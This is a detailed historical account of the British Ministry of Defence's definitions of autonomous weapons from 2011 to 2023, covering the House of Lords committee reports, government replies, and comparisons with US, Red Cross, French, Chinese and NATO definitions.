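# The House of Lords and the British Definition of Autonomous Weapons, 2018 to 2026

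## How the Ministry of Defence and other governments defined autonomous weapons before 2018

An autonomous weapon system is most commonly defined as a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Governments have met at the United Nations since 2014 to discuss whether such weapons need new law, and much of the argument has been about which weapons the term covers. From 2011 the British Ministry of Defence defined a machine as autonomous only if it could understand the purpose behind an order. In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, criticised that definition and asked for a new one, but the government refused.

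### Autonomy, critical functions and the talks in Geneva

Some weapons that fit the common usage have been in service for decades. After an operator switches one on, its sensors and program determine what it fires at and when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016) listed several in a paper for diplomats: systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles, loitering munitions that search a wide area for targets, and torpedoes that lie still underwater for long periods and then attack without a human command.

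Autonomy in this sense applies to particular functions of a machine. An aircraft may take off, hold its height and land by itself while a person still picks every target. The ICRC therefore based its definition on two "critical functions": selecting a target (which includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking) and attacking it. People also exercise control earlier, when they program the weapon and when they decide where and for how long to switch it on. The hard legal and ethical question is whether that earlier control is enough if nobody intervenes once the weapon is running.

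States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, described the CCW as a framework convention with five protocols and room for more. One of the five bans blinding lasers. The members held a first informal meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) in 2014 on France's initiative, and attendance had reached 95 states by the April 2016 meeting, according to Jeangène-Vilmer (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*.

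Later in 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take over the discussion. It reports by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. The members cancelled its first planned session for lack of money, and it first met in November 2017. They scheduled two sessions for 2018, in April and August (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). The agenda included the "characterisation" of LAWS, meaning a description of the weapons under discussion.

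### The British definition, clause by clause

The wording that the Lords committee objected to comes from Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a handbook for commanders and planning staff that the ministry has since withdrawn. An autonomous system, in its terms, is one that

- is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction";
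- uses that understanding, together with what it perceives around it, to "bring about a desired state";
- can decide on a course of action "from a number of alternatives";
- can do so "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present".

The ministry added that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft would be predictable, while its individual actions might not be.

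The British definition depends mostly on its opening clause. Higher-level intent is the purpose behind an order. Soldiers ordered to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross will, if they understand the purpose, leave the bridge when the convoy takes another road. A machine would have to do something comparable to meet the definition.

An older document, Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), contains the same definition almost word for word and shows more clearly how much understanding the ministry had in mind. A doctrine note ranks below a full publication. The retired group captain Ian Shields, in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, explained that such notes go through less rigorous staffing so that guidance can keep up with a fast-moving subject. *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft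 Systems* conceded that no definition would satisfy every community and said that its own was meant to be simple. It added that, under this definition, autonomous systems would in effect be "self-aware", would respond to events at least as well as a manned aircraft, and would need a human level of situational understanding. By that standard, no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous, because nobody could build a system with those abilities.

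The ministry kept the definition in 2017 but left this explanation out of the surrounding text. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a later Lords inquiry, Tom Watts objected that the words about intent set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar.

The remaining clauses narrow the definition less. Software that ranks three radar contacts and fires at the nearest has chosen among alternatives, but it fails the definition because it does not understand why a commander wanted any of them hit. The clause on human oversight comes closest to the common usage. Under that clause, a machine could count as autonomous even while a supervisor watched it, provided it could operate without one.

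The UK Ministry of Defence classed systems that did not meet its definition of autonomous as "automated". An automated system applies predefined rules to its sensor readings to reach an outcome, and a person who knows the rules can predict the output. In 2011 the ministry expected systems with very complex control rules to be sold as "autonomous", and told its staff to keep treating them as automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human levels of understanding.

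The two definitions in the 2017 table also leave out systems that have learned their behaviour from examples but do not understand anybody's intent. Nobody can work out such a system's output from a set of rules, so it is not predictable in the way the ministry required of automated systems, and it lacks the understanding the ministry required of autonomous ones.

### What depended on the definition

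The ministry warned its staff that other countries and manufacturers used "automated" and "autonomous" very differently. It told them that the British usage mattered because it was connected to British policy on autonomous weapons and the British interpretation of international law.

Several official statements rested on this definition. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that fully autonomous weapons were not in existence and "not likely to be for many years, if at all". In 2011 it had reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence, which it distinguished from "complex and clever" automation, would arrive in five to fifteen years. Official statements also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", that commanders and politicians were unlikely to want weapons that could limit their own decision-making, and that the forces needed more automation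 instead.

The claim that Britain had no autonomous weapons depended on the ministry's definition. Under the common usage it was false, because British forces already had guns with an automatic mode that could detect and shoot down incoming rockets. The ministry's definition also limited its promise not to develop autonomous weapons to machines that it believed nobody yet knew how to build.

Campaigners made this objection within days of publication. The group Article 36, in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, welcomed the ministry's admission that other states defined autonomy differently, and said that the promise would be very welcome too "if the UK definition of LAWS was not so far-fetched". It worried that by placing the problem far in the future, Britain left itself free to develop weapons in which algorithms repeatedly make targeting choices,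 since no designer would claim that those algorithms "understand" anything.

The UK Ministry of Defence (2017) answered in a letter that December. It did not accept that its definition permitted weapons with an unacceptably high degree of autonomy. It argued that existing law was sufficient because weapons that met its definition could not satisfy the rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilians from combatants, and so would very probably be illegal already. This did not address Article 36's question, which was about weapons outside the definition.

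The definition also limited what Britain was willing to discuss in the international talks. Britain's position, as *Keeping Control* (2021) quotes it, was that LAWS "do not, and may never, exist" and that existing highly automated weapons did not belong in the discussion.

The UK Ministry of Defence promised that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control", as an absolute guarantee of oversight, authority and accountability. This promise covers every British weapon, so it does not depend on how autonomous weapons are defined. The ministry had taken a similar position in 2011, when it said that it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the chain of weapon command. It remarked then that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the software could properly account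 for the laws of war, but it thought that condition very hard to meet.

The broader promise is hard to interpret because the 2017 publication does not define "control" beside it. The promise is accompanied only by the remark that when a weapon operates in an automatic mode, a person has always had a part in setting its parameters. Article 36 complained about the missing definition.

### The American and Red Cross definitions

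The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was still in force in April 2018, with only one set of administrative changes, made in May 2017. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets" with no further action from a human operator. The definition did not depend on what the machine could understand. It also covered weapons that a human supervisor could stop, which the directive placed in a sub-class of "human-supervised" autonomous weapons.

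A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that a person has selected. Such a weapon may find and track targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, so long as a person decides what to hit. The department also classed "fire and forget" homing munitions as semi-autonomous, provided crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets they chose.

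The definition helps determine which weapons need senior approval. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the forces field them. Supervised weapons for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles are exempt from this review if they do not select people as targets. All autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States could define "autonomous" broadly because it had not promised to forgo weapons it described that way. Human Rights Watch (2023) found the definition almost unchanged in the directive's 2023 replacement.

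The ICRC's 2016 definition is similar. It covers any "weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC deliberately made the definition broad enough to include weapons already in use, reasoning that experience with them can show what makes some acceptable and where new ones might cause problems.

It acknowledged the case for a narrower definition that would identify the weapons of greatest concern. But it reported that many experts saw no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and that the main legal and ethical questions were the same for both. It also observed that machines don't need to be conscious or have human-like intelligence to carry out decisions that people have delegated to them through programming. The British note of 2011 had required human-level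 understanding for a system to count as autonomous.

### Narrower positions: France, China and Germany

Like Britain, France set a high threshold. In 2016 it proposed a definition that *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* calls "very precise, and therefore restrictive". A lethal autonomous weapons system had to be mobile, adapt to its environment on land, at sea or in the air, and select a target and fire lethal munitions without any human intervention or validation. According to *Keeping Control*, France also excluded remotely operated and supervised weapons, whereas the American directive allows a supervised weapon to count as fully autonomous. France kept to its position in 2021, when its *Possible consensus recommendations* again left out automated systems and reserved the "fully" autonomous category for weapons that can act without any human supervision.

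China's list of April 2018 was narrower still. As the national security site Lawfare reported it, a LAWS had five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its environment and expands its own capabilities beyond what people expect.

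A weapon with an off switch does not meet this five-point description. A Chinese paper that the United Nations (2022) circulated four years later uses nearly the same five points to describe the weapons that states might prohibit, on the model of the protocol on blinding lasers.

Germany's position is harder to classify. At the April 2018 session, its delegates argued that states should not treat a working definition as a goal in itself and should first decide what kind of regulation they wanted, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3*. They said that Germany would not acquire weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions to use force against individuals. The word "completely" makes that a narrow class, but the test is still the human role in the decision, not the machine's intellect. The European Union drew a distinction similar to Britain's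 between automated and autonomous systems, telling the GGE on behalf of all its members that it did not consider automated systems to be LAWS.

A government's definition was a poor guide to its policy. The United States had a broad definition and Britain and France had narrow ones, but all three rejected negotiations on new law at the April 2018 session, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. China told the campaign that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Governments also disagreed on whether the GGE needed a definition. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) called one unnecessary, but in November 2017 Britain's armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, told Parliament that the task was "absolutely to get an internationally agreed definition".

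### Two weapons under three definitions

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, entered service in the 1980s. A land version protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. In automatic mode, the crew sets limits beforehand and the gun detects, tracks and fires at anything within them, because a person would have too little time to react to an incoming round.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, the ship's gun Phalanx was an automated weapon even when it selected and engaged targets without further human input, because it follows rules, its output is predictable, and it does not understand the ship's purpose. Under the American definition, operating without further human input after activation makes it autonomous. If the crew can stop it firing, it belongs to the supervised sub-class, and it needs no special approval when defending a crewed ship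 against a sudden attack. The ICRC also counted missile-defence weapons such as Phalanx as autonomous, but thought the existing ones might well be lawful because they perform a single task against a limited type of target in uncluttered surroundings.

The British definition also classes as "automated" a loitering munition that circles over a district for an hour, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored signature, and dives on the first match. The munition follows a simple, known rule, which is to strike if the signal matches. The operator cannot know which radar it will hit, or where or when, but the British definition of "automated" does not require that. Strictly, the 2017 handbook did not cover this weapon, because the ministry did not regard a device as an unmanned aircraft if its main purpose was to deliver a warhead and nobody was meant to recover it. But in its letter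 of December 2017, the Ministry of Defence applied the same definition to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in general.

Under the US definition, whether the munition is autonomous depends on what the operator knew at launch. If a crew had located a particular radar and sent the munition after it, with procedures to keep other radars out of the seeker's view, a person selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the crew knew only that radars of that type might be somewhere in the district, the munition selected the target, so it is autonomous and would need approval from senior officials. Cases in between are arguable because the US Department of Defense did not define a "specific target group", and a lawyer might try to stretch the phrase to cover every radar of one type in a small enough area.

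The ICRC considers the munition clearly autonomous and more worrying than Phalanx, because searching a wider area for a longer time makes the attack harder to predict.

The British promise of human control gives a less certain result for this munition than any of the three definitions does. A person chose the signature, the district and the hour, so the promise permits the munition if setting parameters counts as control, but not if control requires approving each strike. The 2017 publication supports both readings. Its remark about automatic modes mentions only setting parameters, but its example of useful future automation is an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target, reports what it finds to a supervisor, and attacks only after a person has authorised it.

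## The 2018 Lords report and the government's refusal to change the definition

The House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 to consider the technology's economic, ethical and social implications. Its chairman was Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. He later told the House that the committee had collected about 225 written submissions and held 22 sessions of oral evidence over nine months, according to Parallel Parliament (2018), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), on 16 April 2018, with 74 recommendations on subjects ranging from school lessons to patient data.

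The committee's report gave weapons only thirteen paragraphs, and the committee admitted that it had not explored military AI with the thoroughness that "only a full inquiry into the subject could provide". The press notice, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), listed the committee's main conclusions without mentioning the definition. It did include five principles for an AI code, the last being that nobody should give artificial intelligence "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

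### What the witnesses said

The committee found autonomous weapons hard to define, and its witnesses disagreed about whether existing weapons qualified. Alvin Wilby of the arms company Thales counted the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, as autonomous because it can circle over an area and decide which target to attack. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at Sheffield and a long-standing campaigner against such weapons, thought the Harpy was too simple a computational system to count as autonomous. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, said a system told to look for certain features was following "a predictable program" and was not "genuinely autonomous".

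McKendrick's reasoning was close to the Ministry of Defence's account of an automated system. Even Sharkey, the sharpest critic of the British definition, judged the Harpy partly by how sophisticated it was.

The witnesses generally agreed that the amount of human control was the central issue. But Sharkey showed that the common phrase "human in the loop" can cover different kinds of human control. The British Brimstone missile flies to a target that a person has designated and can change course to reach it. The American Patriot system makes an automated decision and gives a person a short time to veto it.

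### The committee's argument

Sharkey told the Select Committee that the ministry required an autonomous weapon to be "aware and show intention", and that this standard was so high that it made the definition effectively meaningless. The 2017 definition requires a system to understand higher-level intent, though it does not use Sharkey's wording. The committee thought this requirement could imply "at least some level of sentience" and concluded that the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments.

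The committee argued that this limited Britain's part in the international talks, but did not explain how. Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, a response published the same week, explained that the definition placed autonomous weapons "in the realm of science fiction", while most states were debating much nearer technology. A delegation using that definition would have little to say about how to control the weapons, because it would believe they did not exist.

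The committee also thought the definition weakened Britain's claim to moral and ethical leadership. The prime minister had said in January 2018 that she wanted Britain to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of AI. The committee believed the British position "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition", which matters in a body that reports by consensus.

The committee's remaining worry was that a "lack of semantic clarity" could lead Britain itself to "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". Sharkey pointed out that the manufacturer BAE Systems described its Taranis unmanned aircraft as autonomous, although the ministry said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The British definition excluded such aircraft quite clearly, so the problem was that worrying weapons could fall outside it, as Article 36 had objected in 2017, more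 than that it was vague.

The committee recommended that Britain realign its definition to be "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world". It asked ministers to form a panel of military and AI experts to agree on the new wording by 16 December 2018, eight months after the report's publication.

The committee wrote that Matt Hancock, then a digital minister, had seemed willing to consider a change of policy, but the answer it quoted from him does not show this. Hancock said that no internationally agreed definition existed, that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, and that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the right place to discuss the matter. The government later gave the first and last of these points as reasons for refusing the recommendation.

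### Whether Britain was out of step

For comparison, the committee printed eight definitions that Sharkey had supplied, from Austria, France, the Holy See, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. None contains the clause in the British definition that the committee objected to, which requires a machine to understand intent. The Red Cross definition and even China's very narrow list of April 2018 also lack this requirement.

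The charge is weaker if one compares which weapons each definition covers. France's definition left out any weapon under human supervision. Italy's covered only systems that decide on the basis of their own learning, adapt independently of any programming and are "entirely beyond human control". Neither would cover a Phalanx gun supervised by a ship's crew. Italy's would also leave out a loitering munition that dives on the first radar to match a stored signature, because the munition only follows its programming. The Dutch definition would cover that munition if nobody could call off the attack, but not a gun that the crew could stop.

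The expert panel would therefore have had to choose which foreign definition to follow, and the committee's phrase "the same, or similar" allowed either the American or the French one. If it had chosen the American wording, Britain would have had to admit that it already owned autonomous weapons and rewrite its promise not to develop them. With the French wording, the ministry could have dropped the clause about intent and continued to say that it had no autonomous weapons.

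There is also some reason to doubt that the definition kept Britain from leading the talks. France had a narrow definition too, yet Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary who supported the committee, told the Lords in November 2018 that France and Germany were already taking the lead. However, France's definition depended on human supervision, which was the subject the other delegations wanted to discuss.

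### The replies of 2018

The ministry first replied two weeks later, on 1 May 2018, in answer to an MP who had asked whether it would realign the definition within the eight months. It said it had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018). It added that the GGE in Geneva had yet to agree on a definition, and that Britain would keep taking part and try to reach agreement as early as possible.

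The committee received the formal response on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). On this subject, the UK Government repeated its May answer almost word for word. It did not mention the expert panel, and it neither accepted nor disputed that the British definition was out of step.

The government's reason does not support its refusal very well. The lack of an international definition might justify waiting before adopting a new one, but it does not explain why Britain should meanwhile keep one that no other state used. The United States had not waited for the Geneva talks before writing its own definition. The committee had also argued that the British definition was one of the obstacles to the agreement the government said it would wait for.

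In *UK must adopt cooperative approach to stop development of killer robots*, the United Nations Association's British branch (UNA-UK) called the reply "highly surprising and obstructive", since the ministry had itself acknowledged in 2017 that other countries defined the term differently. It also saw a contradiction between the reply and the armed forces minister's statement that the task was to get an internationally agreed definition. The government could fairly have said that it still wanted an agreed definition but was declining to change its own first.

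### The concept note of May 2018

In 2018, between the two replies, the Ministry of Defence published *Human-machine teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), a paper on how future forces might divide work between people and machines. Its lexicon repeated the old definition almost unchanged. In an annex, however, the ministry conceded that there is no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, because people use the word "autonomy" subjectively and according to context.

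The annex describes three uses of the word "autonomous". In technical discussion, people call a system autonomous if it copes with its task and surroundings well enough not to need continuous human control. This has little to do with how complex its programming is, and even a landmine can sometimes qualify. In legal and ethical debate, people use the word for things with agency and the power to make independent decisions, which the ministry thought was "arguably" reserved for sentient entities. The ministry repeated that Britain had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but accepted that systems such as Phalanx were "very highly automated". It came close to confirming the committee's suspicion that the British definition implied sentience.

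The ministry thought the concept of autonomy was often more useful in a third, relative sense, in which planners can give a machine more or less freedom for each function, depending on the task and the risk. On this view, how much of the targeting a weapon does by itself matters more than whether the whole weapon counts as autonomous.

The ministry also used the note to warn against writing legal definitions too early. It said that Nevada's legislators had defined autonomous vehicles as those that substitute artificial intelligence for human decisions. The law accidentally restricted the sale of ordinary vehicles with anti-lock brakes and crash avoidance, and the legislators soon repealed it. This example is a good argument against a definition that covers every decision a machine makes, but a weaker one against the American definition, which covers only the selection and engagement of targets.

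In *Shifting definitions*, published in July 2018, the campaign group Article 36 saw "welcome flexibility" in the annex and thought that pressure from Parliament and civil society had probably caused it. This is hard to verify, because the ministry's note appeared only a month after the Lords report. Article 36 granted that the ministry had neither rejected nor replaced the old definition, but thought that treating autonomy as a matter of degree gave officials a way to move away from it.

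In April, Article 36 had welcomed the proposed panel and suggested whom to invite. By July, the group thought it "probably prudent" for Britain not to rush to revise its definition. States in Geneva were converging on human control as the main subject, so the group wanted the government to explain what control people must keep when a weapon identifies a target and applies force to it at a particular place and time. A government could answer that without first agreeing on what "autonomous" means. The group still wanted Britain to support treaty negotiations.

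### The Lords debate of November 2018

The House debated the report on 19 November, four weeks before the committee's deadline. Lord Clement-Jones called the government's response "a mixed scorecard". He complained that the ministry relied on a distinction between automated and autonomous weapons "which no other country shares", and found this deeply worrying because Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drones. He overstated the point, since the European Union had drawn a similar distinction in Geneva and France also left automated systems out of its definition. Only Britain, however, required that the machine understand intent.

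Lord Browne made a different mistake when he said that the British definition "depends on there being no difference between 'automatic' and 'autonomous'" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). The doctrine depends on that difference. The ministry could call Phalanx automated, and therefore not autonomous, only because it treated the two as separate classes.

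He criticised the government's reason for waiting more strongly. The GGE had met again in August without agreeing on a definition and had recommended further meetings. He predicted that "this expert discussion will never end" and wanted the treaty's members to begin negotiations. He also asked the Lords to move directly to the full inquiry the committee had called for. He disagreed with the committee about the panel because he thought legislators and the wider public should take part as well as soldiers and AI experts.

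Lord Henley, a junior business minister, replied for the government. He answered the call for an inquiry by saying that "we continue to engage across government and internationally" and that he would not want to go much further (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). He did not mention the definition or the drones. The Lords did not hold their inquiry until 2023.

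The December deadline passed without a new definition. In January 2019 the defence minister Earl Howe repeated that British weapons would "always be under human control", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2019). A peer later asked what representations the government had received about the definition since the report. In written answer HL15333, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the ministry acknowledged "some representations" from parliamentarians, quoted the committee's recommendation and said again that the GGE had not reached consensus. It did not repeat that it had no plans to change the definition. The exchange probably dates from spring 2019, because Earl Howe answered the next numbered question on 9 May, according to *Autonomous Weapons*.

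### From an unusual definition to none

The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, followed up the 2018 report in December 2020. The ministry was planning a centre for military AI and autonomous systems, and the committee warned that Britain's failure to align its definition with its partners' would hinder the centre's work. It said that fixing this "must be a first priority".

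The UK government replied on 22 February 2021 in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. It agreed that official definitions should not diverge from those of allies, and said Britain had accepted NATO's latest definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy". Those definitions describe autonomous systems in general, and the government said the Ministry of Defence "does not have an operative definition" of lethal autonomous weapons.

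NATO's definition leaves out the disputed clause. It describes an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters", using acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of its situation, and whose course of action may be unpredictable. A machine that has learned from examples to recognise tanks did not fit the old British definitions, but it could meet NATO's without understanding why a commander wants the tanks destroyed.

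The ministers included a table comparing Britain's definitions with those of NATO, the United States, France, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Red Cross. It supports part of the ministry's case, since the United States and France also used NATO's separate definitions of automated and autonomous systems. But those two countries, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Red Cross each had a definition of autonomous weapons, while Britain's entry in that column is "No operative definition". The table does not include the old wording about higher-level intent.

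The ministers said the ministry had adopted its earlier definitions mainly to distinguish autonomous systems from unmanned or automated ones, and "not specifically as the foundation for an ethical framework". This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's legal argument about lethal autonomous weapons in December 2017, which relied on that definition.

The government's claim that there was "no common standard against which to align" was better supported, since the 2018 committee had printed eight different definitions. But the government had used the lack of a common standard to justify keeping a definition in 2018, and in 2021 it used the same reason to justify not having one.

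The ministry also withdrew Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the 2017 handbook that contained the disputed wording. The policy had changed by February 2021 regardless of when the handbook was withdrawn, because the government was by then referring Parliament to NATO's terms. It had dropped the requirement that an autonomous system understand intent, without conceding that the committee had been right about it.

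Lord Browne was not satisfied when the Lords debated the follow-up report on 25 May 2022. He noted that the government had acknowledged that the definitions were "challenging" and had compared them at length, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022). The House was still waiting for the defence AI strategy that ministers had promised in 2021.

### The policy papers of June 2022

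In the strategy, published three weeks later, the UK Government promised to "adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale" while upholding the values of the society that the forces serve. The ministry set out its ethical approach in a companion policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, on 15 June. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022), the paper left open the use of AI in weapons and argued that supervising such weapons in real time "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". The Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on the 2018 committee, asked when the government would regard supervision as such a constraint, and whether a person would still be supervising at the point of any decision to kill.

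Instead of a definition, the government now required "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Christian Enemark, an academic, quoted the phrase to a Lords committee in 2023. He thought that it might gain some traction abroad but that the work of explaining it had "yet to be done", according to UK Parliament. He also had the impression that officials were "visibly uncomfortable" with the term "autonomous weapons systems".

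The second half of the phrase comes close to what the 2018 committee wanted. It covers weapons based on what they do, using much the same functions as the American and Red Cross definitions, regardless of whether the machine understands anything. The loitering munition that searches for a radar signature was only "automated" under the old doctrine, but the new requirement applies to it because it clearly identifies, selects and attacks targets.

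The first half is looser than the earlier promise that weapons would always be under human control. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the ministry promised "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement across the system lifecycle from development to deployment". For the munition, that involvement could include an engineer testing the seeker, an officer choosing the district and the hour, or a supervisor approving the strike. The ministry did not say which of these would be needed in a given context.

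In the same answer, the ministry said its "clear and unchanged" position was that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It then described what it would do "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". The two statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" means something narrower than "autonomous", but the government no longer had a definition of either kind of weapon.

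Campaigners objected to the policy's vagueness and its approach to international law. UNA-UK thought the ministry wrongly assumed that binding rules would hold back the technology, and criticised it for declining to suggest that new law was needed. Article 36 (2023) asked the government to clarify what "context appropriate human involvement" should entail. It had made a similar request about human control in 2018.

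## The 2023 Lords committee and the government's case against any definition

The full inquiry that the 2018 committee had called for began almost five years later. The House of Lords set up its Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Lord Clement-Jones, who had suggested it, became a member. The chairman was Lord Lisvane, a non-party peer who had been clerk of the House of Commons Defence Committee in the 1980s. Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, also joined. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones.

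The 2018 committee had objected to a definition that required a machine to understand intent. By 2023 the Ministry of Defence had withdrawn that wording without replacing it, so the new committee complained that Britain had no operational definition. An operational definition is one a government adopts for its own policy, whether or not other states agree with it.

The ministry defended this position in written evidence quoted in the Lords committee's online summary, *Aspiration vs reality*. The ministry wrote that such terms "have acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that an overly narrow definition could soon be out of date and "inadvertently hinder progress in international discussions".

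### Whether Britain needed a definition

Lord Lisvane opened the first hearing, in March 2023, by asking how the witnesses defined autonomous weapons and why it mattered. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, was "not entirely convinced" that the debate needed a definition, according to the transcript, the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). He gave four reasons:

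- Many definitions cover weapons that have been in use for decades, such as the radar-homing missiles of the 1980s.
- They emphasise autonomy, although a very simple device can be autonomous and what worries people is artificial intelligence.
- Autonomy belongs to particular functions, so a weapon that nobody calls autonomous may still have autonomous functions.
- The technology changes so fast that new systems would soon fall outside any fixed wording.

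Lubell wanted states to clarify how much human involvement existing law requires, and to apply the answer to every weapon. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, agreed and gave an example. Software might identify a target from intelligence data and pass it on for an ordinary fighter jet to attack. The jet is not an autonomous weapon, so a definition of such weapons would not cover the software's role in choosing the target.

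Laura Nolan, a software engineer who has worked with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, thought that artificial intelligence was a worse basis for policy than autonomy. She told the committee in June that the meaning of artificial intelligence keeps changing, and that techniques that counted as artificial intelligence when she was a student are now routine. She also said that the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, does not really use artificial intelligence, according to the House of Lords transcript. A policy limited to artificial intelligence could therefore leave out one of the most often discussed weapons.

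Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, did not mind that her organisation's definition covered old weapons. She said that even a mine meets it, as "a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system". Whoever lays a mine does not know which vehicle or person will set it off, or when.

The Red Cross could accept such a broad definition because it did not want to ban everything the definition covered. Hinds described a second, narrower definition inside the first, for weapons that states should prohibit. It would cover weapons whose effects people cannot predict and limit, and weapons that target people. The rest would remain lawful, subject to limits on their targets and on where and for how long they could operate.

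The witnesses also disagreed about whether new law requires a definition. Lord Browne said that legislators had to start somewhere, and Lubell conceded that a treaty on a particular category of weapons would have to define that category. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, answered that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions, because states work out the terms as they negotiate. Charles Ovink, of the United Nations disarmament office, said that as far as he knew the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. He also warned that a rigid national definition might later stop a country from joining an agreement, according to the House of Lords transcript of 30 March.

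Ovink's warning is a good reason not to write a national definition that is hard to change, but a weaker reason to have none, since a government can revise its own policy without anyone else's consent. If Yusef is right that talks do not need an agreed definition at the start, Britain could take part without one, but it also had no reason to wait for the talks before adopting its own.

Several witnesses offered definitions without much difficulty. Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, used one close to the American wording and named Phalanx and the Harpy as existing weapons that met it. Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, focused on whether a weapon's sensors determine exactly where and when it applies force, according to the House of Lords transcript of 8 June. He counted missile defences as autonomous but thought people controlled them effectively.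 Loitering munitions worried him more, because a weapon's behaviour becomes harder for users to predict as it searches larger areas for longer.

Noel Sharkey had told the 2018 inquiry that the Harpy was too simple to count as autonomous. He now put loitering munitions on the borderline, judging them by what they could not distinguish rather than by their sophistication. A munition that attacks radars treats each one as part of an anti-aircraft site, he said, even if it is on a hospital roof.

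Christian Enemark, the Southampton professor who had commented on the government's 2022 policy, called Britain "a bit of an international outlier" on the definition. But he saw some movement, because Britain had recently co-sponsored a paper in Geneva whose preface described autonomous weapons in much the same terms as the United States and the Red Cross.

James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, gave evidence on 7 September. According to the House of Lords transcript, he said that autonomous weapons were not necessarily difficult to define, but that "a very rigid definition" could have unintended consequences. He then read out the American definition and called it "helpful". Paul Lincoln, a senior official at the ministry, agreed that a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too constraining. He thought that part of the disagreement was about what people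 wanted to use a definition for.

Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that NATO already had a definition of "autonomous". Cartlidge answered "Pass", and Lincoln did not know of it either, although the government had told Parliament in 2021 that Britain had accepted the definition. By the end of the session, Cartlidge had found the text and offered to send it. If neither man knew of the definition, it probably did little to guide the ministry's policy.

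### The committee's two definitions

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution* (HL Paper 16), on 1 December 2023. In paragraph 53 it concluded that the lack of an operational definition made it harder for Britain to make "meaningful policy" on autonomous weapons and to take a full part in international talks. Other states and organisations had adopted "flexible, technology-agnostic definitions", and the committee saw no good reason why Britain could not do the same.

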